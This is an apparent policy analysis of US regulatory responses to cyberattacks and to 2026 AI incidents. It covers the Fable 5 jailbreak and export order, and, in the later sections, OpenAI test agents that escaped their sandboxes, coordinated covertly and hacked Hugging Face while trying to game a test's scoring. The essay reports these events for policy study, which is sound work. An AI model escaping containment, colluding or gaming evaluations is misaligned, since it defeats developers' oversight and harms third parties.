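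The TSA also knew whom to regulate. On 28 May 2021 it required about 100 of the most important pipeline operators to report attacks, keep a security coordinator on call at all hours and look for gaps in their defences. In July it added technical requirements, which operators criticised as rigid and ill-suited to pipeline equipment. In 2022 the TSA rewrote them to specify results and leave the methods to the companies. A pipeline must now be able to keep running safely after hackers get into the office network, which was Colonial's weakness. The TSA has had to keep renewing the directives, and proposed a permanent rule only in November 2024.

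Other attacks help show which of these advantages mattered most. Three weeks after the attack on Colonial, ransomware briefly shut down all the American beef plants of JBS, the world's largest meat company. No agency had a similar power over meatpackers, and no comparable rules followed.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated water companies, but its authority over their cybersecurity was doubtful. In March 2023 it relied on a new interpretation of an old law to tell states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, a court put the requirement on hold, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The next month, hackers linked to Iran broke into equipment at a water authority in Pennsylvania.

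Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, is the hardest case for the usual explanation. Ransomware stopped its systems in February 2024, and many hospitals and pharmacies went unpaid for weeks. The harm was obvious, and the health department already regulated the security of patient records, but it had to consult the public before changing its rules. It proposed stricter rules ten months later and had not finalised them a year after that. The department's rules cover far more organisations than the TSA's directives, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the TSA's power to skip consultation mattered at least as much as the petrol queues.

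SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon had almost none of these advantages. The victims lost secrets, a loss nobody can see, and almost any organisation that buys software could have been the next target. Governments also routinely spy on one another, so American officials could hardly call espionage a new and intolerable kind of act.

### What the May 2021 executive order changed

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline. Officials had been working on the order for months, mainly because of SolarWinds.

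The order set out to remove contract terms that had stopped the government's technology suppliers from telling it about breaches. It gave federal agencies 180 days to encrypt their data and require more than a password to log in. They also had to keep better records of activity on their networks and follow a standard procedure when somebody broke in. To prevent another attack through a software update, the order required officials to set standards for how suppliers develop software and write those standards into government contracts.

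These measures addressed the cause of the SolarWinds attack fairly well, but they applied to private companies only as suppliers to the government. A president can set conditions on what agencies buy, but needs Congress to regulate other companies. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew one of the main requirements, a 2022 instruction that agencies get a signed declaration from suppliers that they had followed secure practices. Each agency now decides whether to require one.

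### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

In December 2020, no general law required FireEye to tell the government what it had found. Congress responded with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Biden signed on 15 March 2022, ten months after the attack on Colonial and less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Organisations in 16 sectors, from energy to finance, would have to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A broader security bill had failed in the Senate in 2012, when business groups opposed it.

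The law binds nobody until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency, finishes a rule to carry it out. Congress gave CISA two years to publish a draft and another 18 months to finish the rule, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the draft in April 2024, only a few weeks late, but then missed the legal deadline in October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026.

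CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the White House still had it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule would then take effect more than six years after the discovery of SolarWinds, even though Congress acted in 15 months.

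Some of the delay was justified. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that the draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Companies objected that it overlapped with other agencies' rules and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. Other delays had little to do with the rule. CISA planned public meetings for the spring of 2026 but postponed them until June because its parent department's funding had lapsed, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

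Once the rule is in force, reports should help CISA warn other likely victims sooner, though they will not prevent the attacks themselves. The agency will also be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report. One executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) expects these powers to turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority".

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Biden's order also created a board to investigate major cyber incidents and publish what it learned, loosely modelled on the agency that investigates American air crashes. The board had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from outside. It had no full-time staff, budget of its own or power to compel evidence.

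The order required the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but the board never reviewed it. According to ProPublica, the Department of Homeland Security, which housed the board, thought that others had already studied the attack closely and assigned the board a newly discovered software flaw instead. The government's auditors objected at first, but then accepted two other documents as a substitute and recorded the SolarWinds review as "fully implemented". One was a secret White House review that the auditors had not seen, and the other mentioned SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes.

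This mattered because the Russian hackers had also used a flaw in a Microsoft product. ProPublica found that Microsoft had known about the flaw and refused to fix it. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited other weaknesses at Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials. Senator Ron Wyden thinks a proper inquiry into SolarWinds might have prevented the second attack. The department replied that the two incidents were quite different. Nobody can now know whether Wyden is right, but no public inquiry examined Microsoft's security culture until after the second attack.

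In its March 2024 report on the 2023 attack, the board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and blamed a series of failures at Microsoft. The company promised to carry out all the recommendations, and its chief executive told staff to put security before other priorities. Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, counts this as proof of the board's worth. He is not neutral, since he led the team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board, but he also lists the board's faults.

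On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was in the middle of its inquiry into Salt Typhoon. The department's memo referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Around the same time, Trump fired the Democratic members of the privacy board that had investigated the collection of phone records. Brookings, a think tank, criticised both decisions.

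Greene's account suggests that the Salt Typhoon inquiry was already having some difficulty. Phone companies worried that whatever they told CISA during the emergency would reach the board, because the board reported through CISA. He regards that reporting line as perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design, and he advises against starting a review while an attack is still going on. These are reasons to repair the board, but the government left it empty. In May 2025 four Democratic senators urged the department to re-establish it (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Trump kept the order that created the board but appointed no new members, and the seats were still vacant in November 2026 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

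On 18 November, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill to create a board that would investigate both cyber and AI incidents. The board would sit inside CISA, the same arrangement Greene regrets, and would have no enforcement power, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

### Telecoms rules and the cyber agency's staff

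The first binding response to Salt Typhoon lasted ten months. In January 2025, days before the change of president, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 law on wiretaps required phone companies to secure their networks against intruders. It also proposed making them certify each year that they had a security plan. In November 2025 the commission, by then under a Republican chairman, voted two to one to revoke the ruling and drop the proposal. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and said the companies had agreed to strengthen their networks voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner said voluntary promises would not stop a foreign state.

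A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks also lapsed, in September 2025. Congress restored it the following February, but only until 30 September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, including warnings to 80 other countries.

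CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, many pushed out by the administration through layoffs and buyouts. Nearly all of its senior officials left. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said that the agency probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026).

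On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. Six days earlier, lawmakers had heard at a congressional hearing that the agency was still nearly 1,000 people smaller than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). With all 600 additions, CISA would still be about 400 people below its January 2025 size, or about 600 below if the figure given at the hearing already included the first 200.

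It also had no permanent director. Starks (2026) reported in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that several senators were blocking Trump's nominee for the job. The White House had just replaced its own top cyber official, temporarily giving that post to the director of national intelligence, who kept his existing job.

### Do repeated attacks dull the response?

One reading of this history is that people get used to cyberattacks. Each one makes the next less surprising, so voters stop demanding a response and officials stop fearing the consequences of doing nothing. An attack by AI agents might then seem like one more hack. Salt Typhoon, one of the worst espionage failures in American history, fits this reading. Few voters seemed to mind when, within a year or so, the government revoked the main rule it had adopted in response, dismissed the members of the board that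 was studying the attack and shrank the agency that should help prevent the next one.

But habituation should make responses weaker over time, and the strongest one came in the middle of this period. By 2021 ransomware had already disrupted British hospitals and the city governments of Atlanta and Baltimore, yet the attack on Colonial still led to binding rules because drivers couldn't buy petrol. Hostility to CISA probably explains the cuts to the agency after 2024 better than habituation does. Trump had fired its first director in 2020 for rejecting his claims of a stolen election (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*), and his officials later accused the agency of censorship.

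On the more hopeful reading, incidents gradually add to the rules. The TSA followed its pipeline directives with similar ones for railways in December 2021, and CIRCIA would extend the duty to report incidents to most critical industries. Chatham House found that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones, which suggests that each new rule should make the next response easier.

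The European Union has built up its rules more steadily than the United States. It replaced its 2016 directive with a much broader one in 2022, and passed a law on the security of digital products in 2024. But the European Commission proposed the 2022 directive three days after the SolarWinds attack became public, so it must have written the text before then. The 2016 directive required periodic reviews, and this requirement seems to have done more to prompt the new directive than any single attack.

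In the United States, the pipeline directives and CIRCIA, which rest on clear powers from Congress, outlasted the change of president in 2025. Four other measures are no longer in effect: the review board and the suppliers' declarations, which rested on an executive order, and the rules for phone companies and water systems, which rested on new interpretations of old laws. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it gives anyone preparing for an AI incident a reason to care as much about a measure's legal basis as about how fast it can pass.

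A run of failures in November 2026 suggests that visible disruption can still get a government's attention. In six days, Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day, the aviation regulator halted departures at every American airport, and a software fault delayed online banking at several large banks. Officials tied none of these failures to hackers, according to Hanson. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes a string of outages that autumn to software patches for flaws that AI had found. By the end of the month the White House had replaced its cyber director and announced the hiring push, a stronger response than the same administration ever made to Salt Typhoon. The outages may not fully explain this response, because CISA had been trying to hire since at least the summer and the president's party had just lost control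 of Congress.

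## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software flaws nobody had yet reported, unlike the known Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited. The model had identified thousands of unreported flaws across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that Anthropic limited the model to about 50 partners because it was so good at exploiting such flaws. The partners, members of a programme called Project Glasswing, could use the model to strengthen their own defences first.

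The warning came from what the model had shown it could do, since it had hurt nobody. President Trump's administration prided itself on removing restrictions on AI developers, yet that spring it began to consider checks on their newest models.

### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and that an early draft would have required the government to vet models before release. By May the officials had a milder draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, lists two notable differences between the May draft and the order Trump signed. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and the final order allowed 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The final order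 also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

Trump postponed a late-May signing of an AI executive order after the White House had invited AI executives to attend, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed the revised order on 2 June, about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

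Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licence.

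| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to strengthen civilian agencies' cyber defences | 2 July | No public announcement by that date |
| A clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes | 2 July | Launched in mid-July |
| A voluntary framework for testing frontier models | 1 August | Finished on time, according to a White House official, but not published |

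AI Central's *Reauthorized* noted the silence on 2 July. CISA, still understaffed, was responsible for the directives and shared responsibility for the other two tasks.

The order addressed the danger that Mythos Preview had revealed by combining tests of new models with repairs to old software. But its test covered only hacking, not, for example, help with biological weapons, and it set no duties for AI companies, only for federal agencies. Officials had changed their original mandatory scheme to a voluntary one. At that point, the model had not caused any public disaster that might have strengthened their bargaining position.

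### Nineteen days offline

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two models with the same underlying system. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The letter did not demand a complete shutdown, though officials may have realised that it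 would cause one.

Anthropic then held talks in Washington. Co-founder Tom Brown led them instead of chief executive Dario Amodei, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. White House officials disliked Amodei's public warnings about AI and his support for Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. AI companies were also unsure whom to persuade, because the president's chief AI adviser, David Sacks, had left his post.

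On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

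### How serious was the weakness?

According to one unconfirmed account, officials said they had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic mentioned no such request in either of its public statements. If the account is true, the order was a last resort; otherwise, officials used one of their strongest powers before asking the company to act.

The White House's concern is easier to establish. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, wrote that the Amazon report had made the White House worry about Chinese access to the technology. Anthropic gives some support to that worry by saying that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so officials who heard on a Friday afternoon of a way past them could reasonably have feared that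 someone would find a more serious one.

Anthropic replied that this gap was tiny. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models could do the same things. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, no leading company could release anything new.

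In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, and all of them succeeded. They included Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Based on these results, the order did not keep any capability in the report from China, because a Chinese model could do the same work.

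Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and did not admit to a mistake. The government might have lifted the controls because it accepted Anthropic's argument, because it got the new classifier, or for both reasons.

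Officials probably overestimated this particular weakness. But their uncertainty was real, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Testers had found none in thousands of hours of testing before the release.

Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Gwern Branwen's objection to warning shots therefore applied here, because the same report could look like a national emergency or a routine bug. After the dispute Anthropic began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

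- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's account suggests that the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. A scale like this would help only if governments accepted the scores, and a developer has a reason to score its own failures leniently.

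### An export law applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department acted three days after the models' release, using export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. Few measures in the earlier cases came faster, and those that did, such as the Federal Reserve's weekend rescue of Bear Stearns, also relied on existing powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export law against a particular frontier model.

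The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies can do freely. The letter required no public consultation. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies several problems with the legal reasoning.

First, the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run the model themselves. Using Fable 5 over the internet does not give anyone its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

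The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services. But the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, which had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The courts may never decide the main question because the government withdrew the order so soon.

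Using an export power also led the government to target foreign users, when the problem was the jailbreak itself. American criminals can use a jailbreak to attack a hospital as easily as foreign ones can. The letter cut off American users only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Fable 5 would have kept running for Americans with its weakness intact.

The order also left organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence without it for two weeks. Investors complained that the order was helping Chinese competitors. The talks led to a repair, although the letter did not require one. The other eight models that could produce the same demonstration stayed on sale.

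Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. With such criteria, companies would have known in advance what worried the government, and the government would have found it harder to single one of them out.

### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic had reason to suspect it was being singled out. In contract talks with the Defense Department, it had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth also said no military contractor could do business with it.

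Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. Harris and Cho summarise the results. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's directive on 26 March. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, ruling that the department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

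The August ruling is good evidence that one department had treated Anthropic unlawfully, but it does not show that the Commerce Department did so in June. The Commerce Department was responding to a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and an unlikely political enemy. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request when it launched the model on 26 June, and warned that this should not become normal.

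OpenAI received a request, however, while Anthropic received an order. Anthropic's tests also suggest that the government could have raised the same complaint about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling. Politics seems to have at least affected the talks, since several reports said that changing the negotiator made them less hostile. Outsiders cannot tell whether politics also prompted the order, partly because the department's letter gave so few reasons.

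### The framework since August

The government's influence over new models outlasted the controls, which were in place for 18 days. Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who received their most powerful models first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a mid-July CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, cited two people who said the administration was now dictating that choice. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not give approvals for private companies' releases.

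The White House briefed companies on its finished framework on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the leading companies had not seen the details before the meeting. The White House kept the text confidential, along with the criteria for deciding which models it covers.

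OpenAI submitted its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and chief executive Sam Altman called the process productive. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a review has ever found a serious problem or delayed a release.

Its effects showed mostly in other countries' access to new models. In September the White House cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems first. Anthropic offered its next model, Mythos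 5.1, only to American organisations, and the British institute did not receive it. The institute had tested Astra before its release, so the policy either came after Astra or was less strict than the official claimed.

Critics objected to the secrecy. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the framework (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but the AI critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House had largely left out developers of open-source models, who would have to prepare for rules that their biggest competitors had already read.

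By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a licensing system in all but name in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. That seems fair, although Trump's order had ruled out mandatory licensing. A company that refuses a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can send it an order like the one in June. The June order may therefore have made the framework more effective than its text alone would have. But the incentive to cooperate depends on who holds office and what they care about, and another administration could remove it without changing the law.

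The Commerce Department centre that does much of the testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less independent. Officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties could speed up a response to a dangerous model, but they could also make it harder for the centre's scientists to give the White House unwelcome findings about whether a model is safe.

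### Who should be able to switch off a model

Most people in this dispute think the government should have some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress sets in law, and it later gave lawmakers a draft bill. The disagreement is about how much officials should have to prove, and to whom, before they act.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad government discretion in an article after the November elections. It said that a government that can shut down any model it considers unsafe can also punish a company for its politics or its models' output. Juan Londoño, a Cato analyst, had warned of this kind of "weaponization" when Trump signed the June order, ten days before the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic.

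Cato wants Congress to name one responsible agency and set a clear threshold of catastrophic harm. The agency would have to prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. The order against Fable 5 would probably have failed that test, because Anthropic knew of no harm that the jailbreak had caused and the capability was available elsewhere.

The counterargument is that officials may need to act before a judge can rule. Cato concedes that wide discretion can prevent a disaster efficiently and that strict safeguards would slow the response. If someone had found a universal jailbreak on 12 June, attackers around the world could have used it within hours. A threshold based on proven harm would also keep officials from acting before a danger hurts anyone.

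The earlier cases suggest that this reply is right about public consultation, which is too slow for an emergency, as it was after the attack on Change Healthcare, but wrong about judges, who can work much faster. American surveillance law lets the attorney general start emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, provided that the government applies to a court within seven days. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on the Friday evening, but by the following Friday he would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models he had left alone.

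The developer would need a right to answer, so that the judge heard both sides. In the phone records programme, judges usually heard only the government's side. Judges might still defer to officials on technical questions. But ordinary lawsuits give a company very little protection against a short shutdown. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling on the Pentagon's first designation, while the export order lasted less than three weeks.

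## The agent attack on Hugging Face and the response in Washington

In July, eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, AI agents at OpenAI began breaking into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No person had ordered the intrusion. Officials now had an actual attack to respond to, whereas in June they had acted on a report about what a model might help someone do.

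### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, on systems that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

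The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July.

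Two reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR and Redwood reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour behind the attack to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Both articles draw on OpenAI's own report, so public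 knowledge of the two months before 7 July comes mostly from the company itself.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked. They do not seem to have been trying to cause damage or gain power. OpenAI called the episode a failure of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security. People can still disagree, in the way Gwern Branwen described, about whether it shows hundreds of AI systems secretly cooperating against their developer's rules or a badly isolated test.

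Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Members of Congress also cited a disclosure by Meta.

### How well it worked as a warning

The attack does fairly well on the seven properties that should make a warning shot effective.

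| Property | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Timely | Probably, since engineers could still shut the agents out |
| Visceral | No; it hurt nobody, and most people have no reason to use Hugging Face |
| Sudden | Yes for the public, though the behaviour had been developing inside OpenAI since May |
| Unexpected | Partly; specialists had seen most of its elements before |
| Attributed to AI | Yes; OpenAI admitted it about a week after the attack ended |
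| Provokes backlash | Yes, though much of it came in September, after AI researchers spoke out |
| Response available | Yes, in the form of several competing bills |

The missing property may matter more than the others, because a compromised server doesn't move people the way a mass killing does. Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

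The clear attribution was also partly luck, because it depended on OpenAI investigating its own tests and admitting what it found. Ten members of the House of Representatives complained about this in a September letter, writing that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by AI companies (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

### From July to December

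The table counts days from OpenAI's statement of 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Bills |
| 10 September | 51 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Inquiry |
| 15 September | 56 | Ten House members ask their leaders for quick legislation | Letter |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary pledge |
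| 30 September | 71 | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies | Inquiry |
| 4 October | 75 | Trump announces a task force on AI | No stated powers |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Election |
| 19 November | 121 | A Commerce Department rule on AI chips takes effect | Binding |
| 3 December | 135 | Trump signs a law on permits and electricity for data centres | Binding |

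Almost at once, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of the first bills, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the means to shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the evidence. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, according to Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026).

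The broader FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July, while the law firm Crowell & Moring dates it to June. Either way, its sponsors must have written most of it before they heard about the attack, so they had a proposal ready when the problem became urgent, as Kingdon recommends.

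Not much happened until September. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, pressed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, said he was resigning because the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

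Hawley, a Republican, opened his investigation two days later. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Both cited the attack, but ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that Coxon's resignation also prompted them to act. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) likewise connects the new proposals to warnings from several current and former employees. The attack gave lawmakers evidence, but Congress became much more active once people inside the companies said they were frightened.

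The Republicans who controlled Washington did not want a law. On 14 September Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the next day the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies "can self-police". In the House letter, seven Democrats and three Republicans called the recent incidents "warning shots" and told the chamber's leaders that Congress might not get another. That week Johnson sent the House home a day early for a recess that lasted until after the election.

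In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He thought any wider bill "would be impossible" before the election, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading a second group's negotiations on a bill about catastrophic risks. Both senators said the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

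Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI.) The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do, but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The White House called it "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied at a Senate hearing the next day that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

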